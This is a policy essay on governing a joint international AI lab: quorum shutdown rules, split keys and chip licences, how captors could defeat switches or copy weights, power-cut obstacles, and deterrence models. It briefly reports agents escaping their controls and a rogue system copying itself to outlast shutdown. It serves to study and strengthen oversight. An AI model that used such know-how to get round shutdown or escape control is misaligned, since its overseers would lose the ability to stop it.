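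Which rule is best depends on how bad a capture would be compared with a false shutdown. Suppose someone attempts a five-member capture in 1% of years. Requiring three members instead of two to stop the lab cuts the yearly chance of a false shutdown by about 1.5 percentage points and raises the chance of an unanswered capture by about 0.05 points. The three-member rule is then better only if a capture is less than about thirty times as bad as a false shutdown. Anyone who fears that the captors would dominate permanently would put the ratio far higher and prefer the two-member rule. The one-member rule is justified only if a capture is at least about 2,600 times as bad, which is not absurd if a false shutdown means a few idle months. A four-member rule makes sense only if a capture does less harm than a false shutdown, and nobody who believed that would want a backstop.

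The table also treats noticing a capture as the same as acting on it. A government that can stop the lab alone may hope that another will do it first and take the blame. If two partners must agree, the government has to show them its evidence, which may expose a mistake. But the government may also persuade them of something false, in which case their agreement adds no new information.

### When everyone believes the same report

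The low figures for false shutdowns depend almost entirely on the assumption that members make mistakes independently. Suppose all ten rely on one monitoring system that gives a false alarm in 2% of years, and all of them believe it. The chance of a false shutdown is then 2% a year under every rule in the table. This is lower than before for the one-member rule, because one source gives fewer false alarms than ten. For the three-member rule it is more than twenty times higher, and the majority rule no longer gives any extra protection against false alarms.

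Even a little sharing of sources causes most of this damage. If each member still has a 2% yearly chance of a false alarm, but a tenth of that chance comes from a common source, the three-member rule produces a false shutdown in about 0.26% of years, three times the figure in the table. A six-member rule would lower this only to 0.2%. Once members share a source, requiring more signatures helps little, and better or more varied sources would help more.

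A shared monitoring system can also miss a capture. If the five members outside the plot all rely on one system that detects 80% of captures, they will all notice a capture or all miss it. The chance of a response under the three-member rule is then 80%, compared with 94% if each member independently had an 80% chance of noticing. The MSADS paper gives the example of the Soviet Union, which ran a secret biological weapons programme of about 40,000 people after signing a treaty against it. Defectors revealed that the programme was about ten times as large as Western intelligence services had thought.

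This would be a practical problem for the lab that Forethought describes. Five of its nine founders are the English-speaking countries of the Five Eyes, an alliance whose members share much of their signals intelligence. Three of them could easily form a quorum of three based on one intercepted message. The charter could require at least one of the three votes to come from outside the alliance, or give members their own inspectors and sensors. Either change would bring the lab closer to the independence that the table assumes, but would also give anyone who had captured the lab one more group whose refusal could block a stop.

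### Splitting a key among members

A quorum or veto that exists only in the charter does not stop someone who seizes control of the lab. Members could enforce a quorum technically by dividing a cryptographic key among themselves, so that a command works only if enough of them take part. The Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir published a simple method for doing this, known as secret sharing, in 1979.

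Suppose the secret is the number 7, hidden in the curve *y* = 7 + 3*x* + 2*x*² as its height at *x* = 0. Member 1 receives the height at *x* = 1, which is 12. Member 2 receives the height at *x* = 2, which is 21, member 3 receives 34, and so on up to member 10. Any three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three members can recover the secret. Members 1, 2 and 3 would calculate 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34, which is 7. Two members learn nothing useful, because for every possible secret there is a curve that passes through their two points. Real systems apply the same idea with enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic that rules out shortcuts. A curve with more terms would require more members.

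Whoever assembles the key from its pieces could stop the lab alone next time. Threshold signatures solve this. Each member signs the command with its own piece, and three partial signatures combine into one valid signature without anyone assembling the key. The chips only have to check the final signature.

A captor could still block a stop command by disconnecting the data centre from the outside world. The members can get round this by making each chip run only while it holds a current licence, and shut down when the licence expires. For any three of ten members to be able to stop the lab, the licence must require eight signatures, because three refusals leave only seven. Five members who captured the lab would then need to steal or extort three more signatures to keep it running.

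The length of the licence determines how quickly the other members can stop the lab. With a weekly licence, a captor could keep computing for up to seven days after they refused to renew it. That is too long if a recursion could be over within days or weeks, as David Abecassis has warned.

But a shorter licence makes accidental shutdowns more likely, because a missed renewal has the same effect on a chip whether the member refused, lost power, mislaid a smartcard or had its government fall. If each member has an independent 1% chance of missing any given renewal, three or more will miss the same one about once in 8,800 renewals. Weekly licences would then stop the lab by accident in 0.6% of years, nearly seven times the false-alarm rate in the table, and daily licences in about 4% of years. Reserve signatories and a short grace period would reduce accidents, though the grace period would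 also give a captor more time.

### Whether the chips could enforce it in 2026

The cryptography for a quorum is mature. Since 2010 ICANN, which coordinates the internet's system of names and addresses, has entrusted seven people with pieces of a key that protects its backups, and any five of them can restore the key. A treaty organisation could use much the same software and smartcards. It would also have to issue new pieces whenever a member joined or left, and cryptographers have workable methods for this.

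Chips are further behind, although some of the necessary technology exists. Nvidia's data-centre chips since the H100 can produce a signed report of the firmware they are running (the built-in software that controls a chip). Intel has sold server processors on which a signed licence unlocks extra functions. Nobody appears to sell a leading AI chip that stops working unless several governments keep signing its licence.

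Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, publicly opposed the idea in August 2025, days after Chinese regulators had questioned it about possible backdoors in one of its products. The company said that its chips had no kill switches and should not have any, because such a feature would help hackers. A joint lab ordering hundreds of thousands of chips might persuade a manufacturer to reconsider, but new chips take years to design, and the ones already installed would lack the feature.

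The hardest engineering problem is that whoever seizes the lab holds the machines. In February 2021, Nvidia began selling a graphics card with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at mining Ethereum. Within weeks the company mistakenly published a driver that removed the limit, and by May 2022 miners had software that defeated it completely. The limiter was a commercial measure, far weaker than a treaty would require, but a government that had seized a frontier lab would also have far better engineers than the miners and much more to gain.

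Nvidia's mistake with the driver also shows that anyone who can issue official updates can remove the switch. If the chipmaker is subject to the host state's law, the host might order it to sign an update that removes the switch. Members would have to require the same quorum for firmware updates as for licences. They would also need to inspect the design before manufacture, since a hidden way round the lock would make it irrelevant how the keys are distributed.

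A cruder switch could be ready much sooner because it needs no new chip. Members could fit the power supply with circuit breakers that stay closed only while enough members keep signing. But the captor's electricians could run a cable round the breakers. Guards, cameras and sealed enclosures would slow them down, though this might not be enough if the captor expected to gain a decisive advantage quickly.

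Members would also need to find out whether the switch had worked. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Barnett and Scher's research agenda uses "off switch" to cover humanity's ability both to monitor AI development and to restrict it. A joint lab needs both abilities. If the other members cannot see whether the chips have stopped, they cannot tell whether they have ended the capture or only warned the captor. For the next few years, then, members could easily build a quorum into software but would struggle to enforce it against whoever occupied the building.

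### Members that can strike and members that cannot

MSADS would let a member with suitable missiles stop the lab alone. In theory, this brings back the one-member rule for the strongest states. Suppose three of the ten members in the example could carry out a strike. If each did so whenever it had a false alarm, they would wrongly destroy the lab in nearly 6% of years, however many signatures the switch needed.

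Governments would be much slower to launch missiles than to withhold a signature. In one version of the escalation ladder, a strike comes only after trade restrictions, cyberattacks and sabotage have failed, which gives the attacker time to discover a mistake.

For strikes to cause no more false shutdowns than the three-member switch, each of the three states would have to strike in no more than about one in seventy of its false alarms. That much restraint seems achievable for an open attack on another member's territory, which could start a war. It is much less certain for a cyberattack or covert sabotage, which a state could also carry out alone and might hope to deny. The lower steps of the author's ladder make a missile strike less likely, but they also give a nervous government less risky ways to bypass the quorum.

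A host state can stop the lab without missiles or hackers by cutting off the electricity or sending in the police. Under Forethought's layout, the United States could shut down half of the lab's compute whatever the charter required. Any joint lab with buildings on national territory has this problem. A quorum rule mainly restrains the members that neither host the lab nor can attack it, who are usually the weaker ones.

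The low threshold for the switch is meant to reduce this inequality. A small state without missiles could help stop the lab if it found enough partners, which in a lab of ten members would mean two others. It would have more say than under MAIM between rivals, where only states capable of sabotage have any, and more than under majority rule if the large states usually voted together.

This answer depends on counting members rather than shares. If a 30% threshold meant to empower small members applied to the equity in Forethought's lab, the United States, with 52%, could stop the lab alone. The other eight founders and the states rewarded for not training frontier models would together hold only 25%. Even if companies bought the remaining equity and only voting shares counted, these smaller states would have 32.5% of the votes and would still need almost all of them to agree.

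The answer also depends on whether the switch survives the capture. In the earlier case, five of ten members collude and the rest can stop the lab with three signatures. If the captors have an even chance of disabling the switch, the chance of a successful response drops from 94% to 47%. If the switch fails, the outcome depends on which side the three militarily capable members have taken. If all three are outside the plot, and each would strike half the time when it noticed a capture, there is a 78% chance that at least one would strike. If all three are among the captors, the five members outside the plot have no other way to stop the lab.

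Strikes therefore add most to the lab's protection when the switch is unreliable, as it would be with 2026 hardware. If captors could not disable the switch, strikes would contribute less to stopping a capture but would still carry a risk of mistakes. Weak members benefit indirectly at best. They gain a possible protector but cannot make it act, and the states best able to protect them are also among the most likely to capture the lab.

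Besides remote shutdown, MSADS mentions destruction mechanisms that the organisation would install in the large computing clusters in advance, which could narrow the gap. This is a version of Barnett and Scher's question about placing bombs under data centres. If the charges needed the same split keys as the licences, three small states could do physical damage that would otherwise take a missile force. A mistake would then destroy the machines rather than just set work back by some weeks, so the members might want a higher quorum for destruction than for shutdown. The captor could also try to remove the charges, as it could the switch, though a botched attempt might set them off.

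Members could also make a strike lawful only after a quorum had ordered a shutdown and the captor had disobeyed. A state that attacked without such an order would find it harder to claim that it was defending the charter, and the lab's weaker members would have a part in the decision, though a treaty clause would not physically restrain a missile force. MSADS deliberately omits this condition. If eight of ten members had joined the capture, the remaining two could never assemble three signatures, so requiring a quorum would remove the last check in the situation that check was designed for.

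## What members could disable, and what would survive

A quorum rule settles who may order a stop, but not how to carry it out. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), argues that American policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglect how to do it. Most plans for a joint lab also neglect how to carry out a stop.

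### How soon each part stops, and for how long

A lab depends on power, cooling, chips, network links, staff, deliveries of new chips and the model weights. Losing almost any of these would slow or halt its work, but a captor only has to restore whatever the other members have interrupted. The members therefore need to know how soon an interruption would take effect and how long the captor would take to undo it. The times in the table are rough estimates for a large site.

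| Part of the lab | Who could interrupt it | Visibility | Time to take effect | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Host state, utility or lab staff; others by cyberattack or strike | High, though a cyberattack may look like a fault | Minutes to days, depending on backup | Hours after a switch-off; a year or more if large transformers need replacing |
| Cooling | As for power, plus the water supplier | High on site, low from outside | Minutes to hours | Days to months |
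| Installed chips | Lab staff, host, or a member with missiles; a quorum, if an off-switch works | High for destruction; members need inspections to confirm a lock | At once, or when a licence expires | When members lift the lock; months to years after destruction |
| Networks | Telecom companies and states where cables land | High | At once, but only for work that needs outside links | Hours to weeks |
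| Staff | The staff themselves, or governments that recall their citizens | High | Days to weeks | Months or longer |
| New chips | States that make chips or chipmaking machines | High | Months to years | Over a decade to rebuild the supply chain |
| Weights | Whoever holds the files or the keys | Low, since nobody can easily prove that no copy remains | At once | Under an hour from a copy; months by retraining |

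Switching off the power works quickly but is easy to reverse. Withholding new chips is slow to take effect, though very hard to reverse. Missiles could quickly destroy the installed chips and do lasting damage, at the risk of war. A reliable lock on the chips would be quick, lasting and peaceful, but nobody sells one.

The supply of new chips is the members' strongest peaceful lever. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, and it relies on a machine that only the Dutch company ASML makes. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, estimates that replicating this supply chain would take over a decade, even for technologically advanced countries. The website accompanies a 2025 book that argues against building superintelligence, and it describes its ideas as first drafts. But the captor's existing chips would wear out slowly.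 When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, it recorded 148 chip faults in 54 days. Even if every fault meant replacing a chip, that would be about 6% of the chips a year. A captor could train on the remaining chips for years, though it would fall behind anyone who kept buying new ones.

Staff can have more influence than their formal position suggests. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Members of a joint lab could recall their own citizens, and whoever had captured the lab would struggle to replace top researchers. But recalling staff would be least effective when members most needed it to work, because a lab whose models could do most AI research would need fewer people.

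Cutting the lab off from the internet would not by itself stop a training run if the data and the chips are in the same building. It would stop the captor from selling access to the model or sending the weights elsewhere, but only if the disconnection were complete. Colgan and colleagues note that blocking every route means reaching many private companies, and that one missed route could defeat the effort.

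*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) treats many of these parts as targets in a contest between two states. Clancy and Naugle work at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, which designs components for American nuclear weapons. In their model, each state tries to build up its own AI and degrade its rival's by affecting the supply of chips, electricity, cooling water, data sets and skilled workers. It might use force, cyberattacks, economic pressure or diplomacy, or stir up local opposition to a data centre. The inputs take different lengths of time to replace, so a state with plenty of chips may still have to wait for the electricity to run them.

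The model diagrams causes and effects but doesn't simulate them numerically, so it cannot rank these methods. Clancy and Naugle leave out poisoned training data and tampered chips, which a saboteur who wanted to stay hidden might prefer. They also assume that each state has its own facilities to defend, whereas members who sabotage a joint lab damage their own property.

### Cutting the power

Colgan and colleagues examine whether US authorities could stop a data centre by cutting its power, the most obvious method. In their main scenario, an AI system has escaped its developer's control but is running on machines that the authorities can identify. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could cut the power both quickly and lawfully. The realistic route is through the courts. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that the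 rules for the grid do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, and that a rogue system might copy itself before a court order took effect.

The paper puts a power cut last in a sequence of six responses because it is the most damaging and least precise. The earlier steps are to monitor the system, revoke its credentials and network access, shut down the model, shut down the building and compel internet companies to disconnect it. If a host state captured a joint lab, the other members would lose most of these options at once. The host would control the monitoring, the accounts, the model and the building, and could give orders to the local grid operator. The other members might still persuade foreign telecom companies to cut international links.

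Losing grid power may not stop the machines. Colgan and colleagues mention two recent events in which data centres kept running on backup power after losing their grid connection. Gottlieb, citing the state's environment agency, writes in *Data Centers and Outages* that data centres used backup power for several days after a substation fire in Loudoun County, Virginia, in the summer of 2025.

Generators can run for as long as fuel arrives. *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that 10,000 advanced chips would need about one tank truck of diesel a day. Project Rainier, the Indiana site that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic, has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end chips, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. At that rate, it would need about 47 trucks a day. Other members could count the trucks by satellite but could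 not stop them at the gate. Some AI data centres also have on-site gas turbines, which don't need fuel delivered by truck.

The legal obstacles would hardly hinder a host that had already broken the lab's treaty. They would matter more if the lab's managers had taken control and the host wanted to help the other members. The host might then be the only member able to cut the power without violence, but its own electricity law could delay it while the managers copied the weights. Members could require the host to pass a law in advance that lets its grid operator disconnect the lab whenever a quorum orders it. This would take little effort and help against the managers, but a host that wanted the lab for itself could ignore it.

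Companies are also trying to build shutdown systems into their own operations. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that a powerful AI system runs across many computers, so unplugging one of them would not stop it. OpenAI overhauled its response system after its agents escaped their controls and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and now wants severe problems to trigger a fully automatic shutdown. This could help against an AI system that nobody controls, but a person who had captured the lab and had authority over its software could disable the automatic shutdown.

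### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, shortly after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which advises the industry, called this the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud-computing provider (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*). Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed the strikes and said it had chosen Amazon for supporting the American military (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

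Amazon Web Services (AWS) reported structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting at its data centers, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). AWS said a drone had landed near the Bahrain site, while Clancy and Naugle attribute the damage there to debris from a drone that was shot down. The guards, fences and cameras at the sites can keep out intruders, but they can't stop missiles.

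AWS divides each region into at least three zones, within 100 kilometres of one another, so that the others can take over if one fails. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at the same time. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that standard recovery plans failed because they relied on zones backing each other up after a local failure such as a fire. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reported at the time that about 60 services went down.

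Recovery was slow. At the end of April, AWS still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted and expected repairs to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). A second zone in Bahrain also failed that month. In September, AWS said it could not restore access to its Bahrain region or to one of the three UAE zones, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. The company promised another update on Bahrain in early 2027.

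This is good evidence that a few fairly cheap weapons can disable a data centre for more than six months, though the continuing war may have caused some of the delay. It is weaker evidence that an attack on a data centre stops its users' work. Most customers in Bahrain had moved to other regions before the second zone failed, and others restored their systems from backups. The data that AWS could not recover existed only at the damaged sites.

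A captor that had copied the lab's weights would be in much the same position as the customers who moved in time, but it would have more trouble finding new computers. A frontier training run needs an enormous cluster, while a business can often run its software on a modest number of rented servers.

### Why the weights outlast the machines

A model's weights are small compared with the facilities that produce them. A trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Copying them over a connection of ten gigabits a second takes about 27 minutes. Labs can slow down remote thieves by limiting how much data leaves the building, which Anthropic said in 2025 it had begun to do. With a limit of one megabit a second, sending the same file would take about six months. But such a limit wouldn't stop a captor inside the building from carrying the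 weights out on a drive.

Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training it. DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 on 2,048 chips, yet one server with eight recent chips can run R1. Colgan and colleagues point out that the sites that can run a dangerous system are therefore smaller, more numerous and harder to see than those that can produce one. Members might destroy the lab's data centres and still not know where the captor was using its copy.

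Disabling the lab would slow the captor's efforts to train a successor. If the captor's own largest cluster were three to ten times smaller than the lab's, the margin Forethought has in mind, a training run that takes the lab three months would take the captor nine to thirty. The other members could use that time to rebuild or negotiate.

The delay might be much shorter, because the captor could use its copy for AI research. Discovering an algorithm that needed only a tenth of the compute would make up for even the largest of these disadvantages. A copy would be less useful under MAGIC's worldwide ban on large training runs, since the captor would have no other large cluster to move to unless it had secretly built one.

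### Who holds the weights

If the weights exist only inside the lab, the threat of disablement can be very strong, because members who destroy or lock every copy in time leave the captor without the model. But they would also lose the model and have to repeat months of training, which might make them hesitate. And the captor may need only an evening in the building to copy the weights. The data losses in the Gulf show why a prudent lab would keep backups elsewhere, and members would then have to reach those too.

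If every member had a copy of the model, the threat to disable the lab would have little force, because a member that captured the lab could keep using its own copy after the others stopped the lab. That member would also gain less from the capture, because it couldn't deprive the others of a model they already had. This protection would last only until the captor trained a better model, and members with few chips couldn't do much with the old one.

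More copies would also give thieves more targets. If each of nine members had a 2% chance per year of a spy stealing its copy, the chance of at least one theft a year would be about 17%. The thief might be a state outside the lab, whose machines the members could not switch off.

Forethought's plan splits the decryption key into nine parts and requires six of them to decrypt the weights, so a host with the encrypted file would need the help of five other founders to use the model. But computing directly on encrypted weights is far too slow for a large model, so the lab would have to decrypt them whenever the model was running. A captor that took over the lab while the model was running would find the weights already decrypted in the machines.

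Recent Nvidia chips can hold decrypted weights in protected memory, which makes theft harder for someone who controls only the software. But whoever holds the building can also attack the hardware. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company showed that inexpensive equipment could extract secret keys from the protected modes of Intel and AMD server processors. Members can therefore expect this protection to delay a well-equipped government but not to stop it indefinitely.

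While the protection holds, split keys make a power cut much more effective. The chips' working memory loses its contents without power, and the captor would need six parts of the key to load the model again. A complete outage of a few minutes could therefore stop the model for as long as four founders withheld their parts. The lab could make such an outage easier to cause by having no backup power for the machines that hold decrypted weights. But six governments would then have to take part in the restart after every accidental outage, and if four founders lost their parts of the key, nobody could open the file again.

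Split keys look like the best of these arrangements for deterring capture. They let members deny the captor the model without destroying it for everyone, which makes the threat easier to believe. But members can deny the captor the model only if they can interrupt the machines before the captor extracts a usable copy.

### The host's head start

The host state can act from inside. It could send in police under the pretext of a security check and start copying the weights before the other members understood what was happening. It could then guard the site, repair damage, let fuel trucks in and keep inspectors out.

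The other members would have to act from abroad. They could withhold chips peacefully, but this would take months to hurt the lab. A cyberattack could work faster and a missile strike faster still, but the host would treat either as an attack on its territory.

Clancy and Naugle compare AI with air power, where a country that relies on another's airfields may lose access to them in a crisis. Members without facilities of their own could likewise be unable to enter the lab, even if they owned most of it on paper.

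A treaty could reduce the host's advantage by giving the site the legal protection of an embassy and posting guards from several members there. The guards couldn't hold out against an army, but the host would have to overpower them openly, which would be strong evidence of a capture. If the guards could also operate the off-switch by hand, they might stop the machines before the host's soldiers reached them. But they could also stop the lab by mistake, so members would have to decide whether the guards needed a quorum's order to use the switch.

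### One site, several sites or neutral ground

A single site is the easiest to inspect and switch off, but whoever seizes it has the whole lab, and the other members cannot shut it down without stopping all of their own work. Splitting the lab among several nearby buildings would change little. In the Gulf, zones up to 100 kilometres apart protected well against accidental failures but poorly against an attacker who targeted more than one.

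Spreading the lab across several countries limits how much of it any one host can seize. The 1946 plans for atomic energy discuss dispersing plants for a similar reason. With five equal sites in five member states, a host that seized its own site would have 20% of the compute, and the other four members would have four times as much between them. If they also had the weights, they could continue the project and probably stay ahead. They could also switch off the captured site without stopping their own, which would make their threat to do it more believable.

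Forethought's layout gives less protection because half of the compute would be in the United States. If the American government took that half, the other founders would have only the same amount, spread over several countries, and the United States could add many other chips to its share. The split keys would help the other founders, since the eight of them could decrypt the weights together and the United States could not alone.

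Several sites are also harder to run as one lab than a single site, though Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had linked data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta so that they could train models together. If a joint lab's training runs needed every site, any host could halt them by withdrawing its machines, which would bring back the one-member rule whatever quorum the charter required. If each site could train a frontier model by itself, a captor could continue with the site it had seized. Members could avoid both problems by making each run depend on most of the sites but not all, though they would have to pay for spare capacity.

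A neutral host with few chips of its own, such as Singapore, would struggle to train a successor to a captured model, but it would also struggle to stop a powerful member from taking the site by force. Limited electricity supply could rule out some hosts. Project Rainier draws an estimated 751 megawatts, about half the total capacity of Singapore's data centres in 2024.

A site outside the main rivals' territory may still be drawn into their wars. The UAE and Bahrain had not launched the attack on Iran, but they hosted American bases, and the data centres belonged to an American company. The rivals would have less reason to attack a lab they owned together, though a state outside the lab might still attack it.

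After the March attacks, the UAE began revising its plans for a large AI data centre. According to Reuters, it is considering dispersed facilities and underground, blast-resistant buildings. A joint lab's host could make a good case for the same precautions against outsiders. But they would also protect a captor from the other members. Those members would lose much of their ability to stop the lab from outside and would have to rely more on the switch and the keys.

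## When the threat keeps members to the rules

Members' power to disable the lab protects its charter only if anyone thinking of capturing the lab expects them to use that power in time. Members also have to leave the lab alone when nobody is trying to capture it. A small model shows what each condition requires and why larger stakes make both harder to meet. Its numbers are illustrative, so the comparisons between them matter more than the values.

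### How likely a stop has to be

| | The lab runs by its rules | Members disable the lab | The capture succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary member | *s* = 10 | *d* = 0 | *v* = −50 or −500 |
| Would-be captor | *S* = 10 | *D* = −5 | *W* = 30, 100 or 1,000 |

Each number stands for the value of everything that follows. *D* is lower than *d* because a failed captor also loses its partners' trust and may face sanctions.

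The threat is credible only if *d* > *v*. A member that would rather live under the captor than lose the lab has no reason to use the switch, and a captor can exploit this by promising to treat the other members well. If they believed the promise and put *v* at 2 instead of −50, they would keep the lab running. A member has reason not to disable a well-run lab only if *s* > *d*. That may not hold for a state with a strong AI programme of its own, which could gain if its partners lost the lab.

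Let *p* be the chance that the others disable the lab before the captor has what it wants. An attempt is then worth *pD* + (1 − *p*)*W* on average. The captor holds back only if this is less than *S*, which means

*p* > (*W* − *S*) / (*W* − *D*).

A stop comes in time only if somebody notices the capture, enough members decide to act, and the machines stop. In the last column of the next table, these three steps are assumed to be equally likely to succeed.

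| Value of a successful capture (*W*) | Required chance of a timely stop (*p*) | Required chance for noticing, deciding and stopping, each |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 57% | 83% |
| 100 | 86% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 98.5% | 99.5% |

As *W* grows, the requirement approaches 100%. Only certain failure would deter a state that saw no limit to what it could gain.

In the earlier example of ten members, any three of whom can stop the lab, the others respond to a host acting alone more than 99.9% of the time, which is enough to deter it from every prize in the table. But if the host has an even chance of disconnecting the switch first, *p* falls to about 50%, which does not deter it from even the smallest prize. Making the switch harder to disconnect would therefore do more to deter a lone host than changing the quorum. If the switch works, the others respond to a plot by five members 94% of the time, which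 deters the five as long as none of them expects to gain more than about 250.

A member's payoff from following the rules, *S*, matters as much as the prize. If *S* fell from 10 to 0, because the lab did badly or the member lost influence in it, the required *p* for the smallest prize would rise from 57% to 86%, the same as if the prize had more than tripled. If *S* fell to −5, a failed capture would leave the member no worse off than following the rules, so no threat would work. Rehman and colleagues made essentially this objection to MAIM between rivals.

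Nobody knows how large *W* is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, like Wildeford and Delaney, doubt that winning a race to AGI would bring a decisive advantage. They therefore lower the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as when neither state races, so a state no longer gains by racing when its rival does not. If capturing the lab were worth no more than complying, the lab would hardly need a backstop. But these doubts apply less to a joint lab that is far ahead, because a captor would start with a lead that no single racing state has.

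The captor also acts on what it believes *p* to be, even if it is wrong. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that, between rivals, some official may always have missed the threat. Members of a joint lab have an advantage because they can set out the threat in a treaty and practise carrying it out. An annual drill that stopped every chip for an hour would cost little and show a doubtful host that the switch worked, but it would also reveal the switch's workings and perhaps where to attack it.

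### How little suspicion is enough

Now suppose a member sees worrying signs and thinks there is a chance *b* that a capture is under way and will succeed unless someone stops it. If it disables the lab, it gets *d*. If it waits, it can expect *bv* + (1 − *b*)*s*. It does better by striking when

*b* > (*s* − *d*) / (*s* − *v*).

If *v* is −50, the member strikes once it thinks a capture is more than 17% likely, and if *v* is −500, once it thinks a capture is more than 2% likely. The threshold is one divided by the number of times worse a capture would be than a needless shutdown. That number is 6 in the first case and 51 in the second.

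If a more powerful lab is both a bigger prize for the captor and a bigger danger to everyone else, higher stakes cause problems on both sides. The captor will accept a higher risk of failure, so the members need more reliable means of stopping it. The members will also be ready to use those means on weaker evidence. It could be rational for a government to shut down the lab over a suspicion that had only a 3% chance of being true.

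How much suspicion an alarm should raise depends on how common capture attempts are. The monitoring system described earlier detects 80% of attempts and gives a false alarm in 2% of years. If someone attempts a capture in 1% of years, an alarm is correct about 29% of the time, and the member should strike at either value of *v*. If attempts occur in only 0.1% of years, an alarm is correct less than 4% of the time, and the member should strike only if it would lose 500 from a capture.

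The threat weakens when it seems to be working best. Once members believe that attempts happen less than about once in 200 years, those with *v* at −50 should ignore the alarm, and a captor who realises this can go ahead with an attempt. The threat therefore cannot reduce attempts to zero if members respond only when an alarm is convincing enough. To achieve that, they would need better evidence or a way to commit themselves to respond.

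A less damaging first response would also help. If members could pause the lab briefly at a loss of 1, the threshold for pausing would be 1.7% with *v* at −50. They would pause more often by mistake, but each mistake would lose only a tenth as much, and they could inspect the site before doing anything more drastic. This works only if the captor cannot use the pause to remove the weights or dismantle the switch.

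The model so far includes no retaliation against a member that strikes. Suppose retaliation lowers the member's payoff by 5 whenever it tries to disable the lab, whether or not there was a capture and whether or not the attempt works. With *v* at −50, the threshold doubles to 33% if the attempt works half the time. If it works one time in ten, the member gains nothing by striking even when it is certain of a capture. A powerful host can therefore weaken the backstop by making it unreliable and threatening anyone who tries to use it.

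### Hostages and shared risk

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote much of the early theory of deterrence, dealt with the captor's incentives and the members' credibility in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He noted that rulers once exchanged hostages to guarantee their agreements. A king whose son lived at a neighbour's court could promise peace more convincingly, because the neighbour could harm the son if the king broke his word. Schelling saw the nuclear stand-off in similar terms, with whole populations as the hostages.

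A member's investment in a joint lab can be a hostage if the others can take it away. In the model, a larger hostage lowers *D*. If the captor lost 50 instead of 5 in a failed capture, the required *p* would fall from 86% to 60% for a prize of 100, but only from 98.5% to 94% for a prize of 1,000. Lowering the required *p* to 57% for the largest prize would take a potential loss of about 730, and ordinary investments are unlikely to be worth three quarters of a decisive advantage.

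The strength of the threat also depends on where the chips are. If the host pays for chips on its own territory, its partners gain very little leverage, since the host can defend those chips and perhaps restart them. Partners who pay for chips in the host's buildings give the host leverage over them, because it could seize the chips. A host that wanted to reassure its partners would place a large part of its computing in their countries, behind a switch they controlled. Even this would work only until the host was strong enough to take its chips back.

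Schelling's other idea applies when a threat is hard to believe because carrying it out would badly hurt the person making it. Nobody believes a passenger in a small boat who threatens to sink it and drown everyone, but a passenger who starts rocking the boat is more persuasive, because it may tip over even if the passenger does not want it to. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance.

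Such a threat could help members who think *d* < *v*, perhaps because the captor is treating them well or because shutting the lab down might start a war. They wouldn't order a shutdown after a capture, but they could arrange beforehand for a capture to make one likely. The lab's multinational guards might have standing orders to use the manual switch in a crisis, and no government could be sure of calling them all off. With a 10% risk of a shutdown on each day after the seizure, a captor would face the required *p* for a prize of 30 only if it needed at least nine days to secure its gains. The minimum would be 19 days for a prize of 100 and 40 days for a prize of 1,000.

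A slow captor might therefore hold back, but one that expected to finish within a week would not. The threat also deters less as the captor gets closer to its goal, because on the last day it faces only a 10% risk.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Why would members reach this point if they could agree on something better for everyone? Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked the same question about states that go to war, since fighting is costly and there is nearly always a settlement that both sides would prefer. He found two main reasons why sensible governments may still fight. They may hide or exaggerate their strength to get a better deal, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal, which is called a commitment problem. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that both causes, but especially commitment problems, create a significant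 risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. It is about separate national projects, but rivals who join the same lab still face a commitment problem.

Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise not to shoot. Meeting repeatedly does not help, because the one who trusts too much will be dead.

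Ordinary cooperation between states depends heavily on their expecting to deal with each other again. Suppose a member gets 10 a year by following the rules and could take 30 once by cheating, after which the others would exclude it and it would get nothing. It should comply as long as it values next year's payoff at more than two thirds of this year's. But if cheating means capturing the lab, it brings 30 every year, because nobody can exclude the captor afterwards. Cheating then yields three times as much as complying, however much the member cares about the future. Reputation and the threat of exclusion can therefore support the lab's daily business, but they offer almost no protection against a decisive capture.

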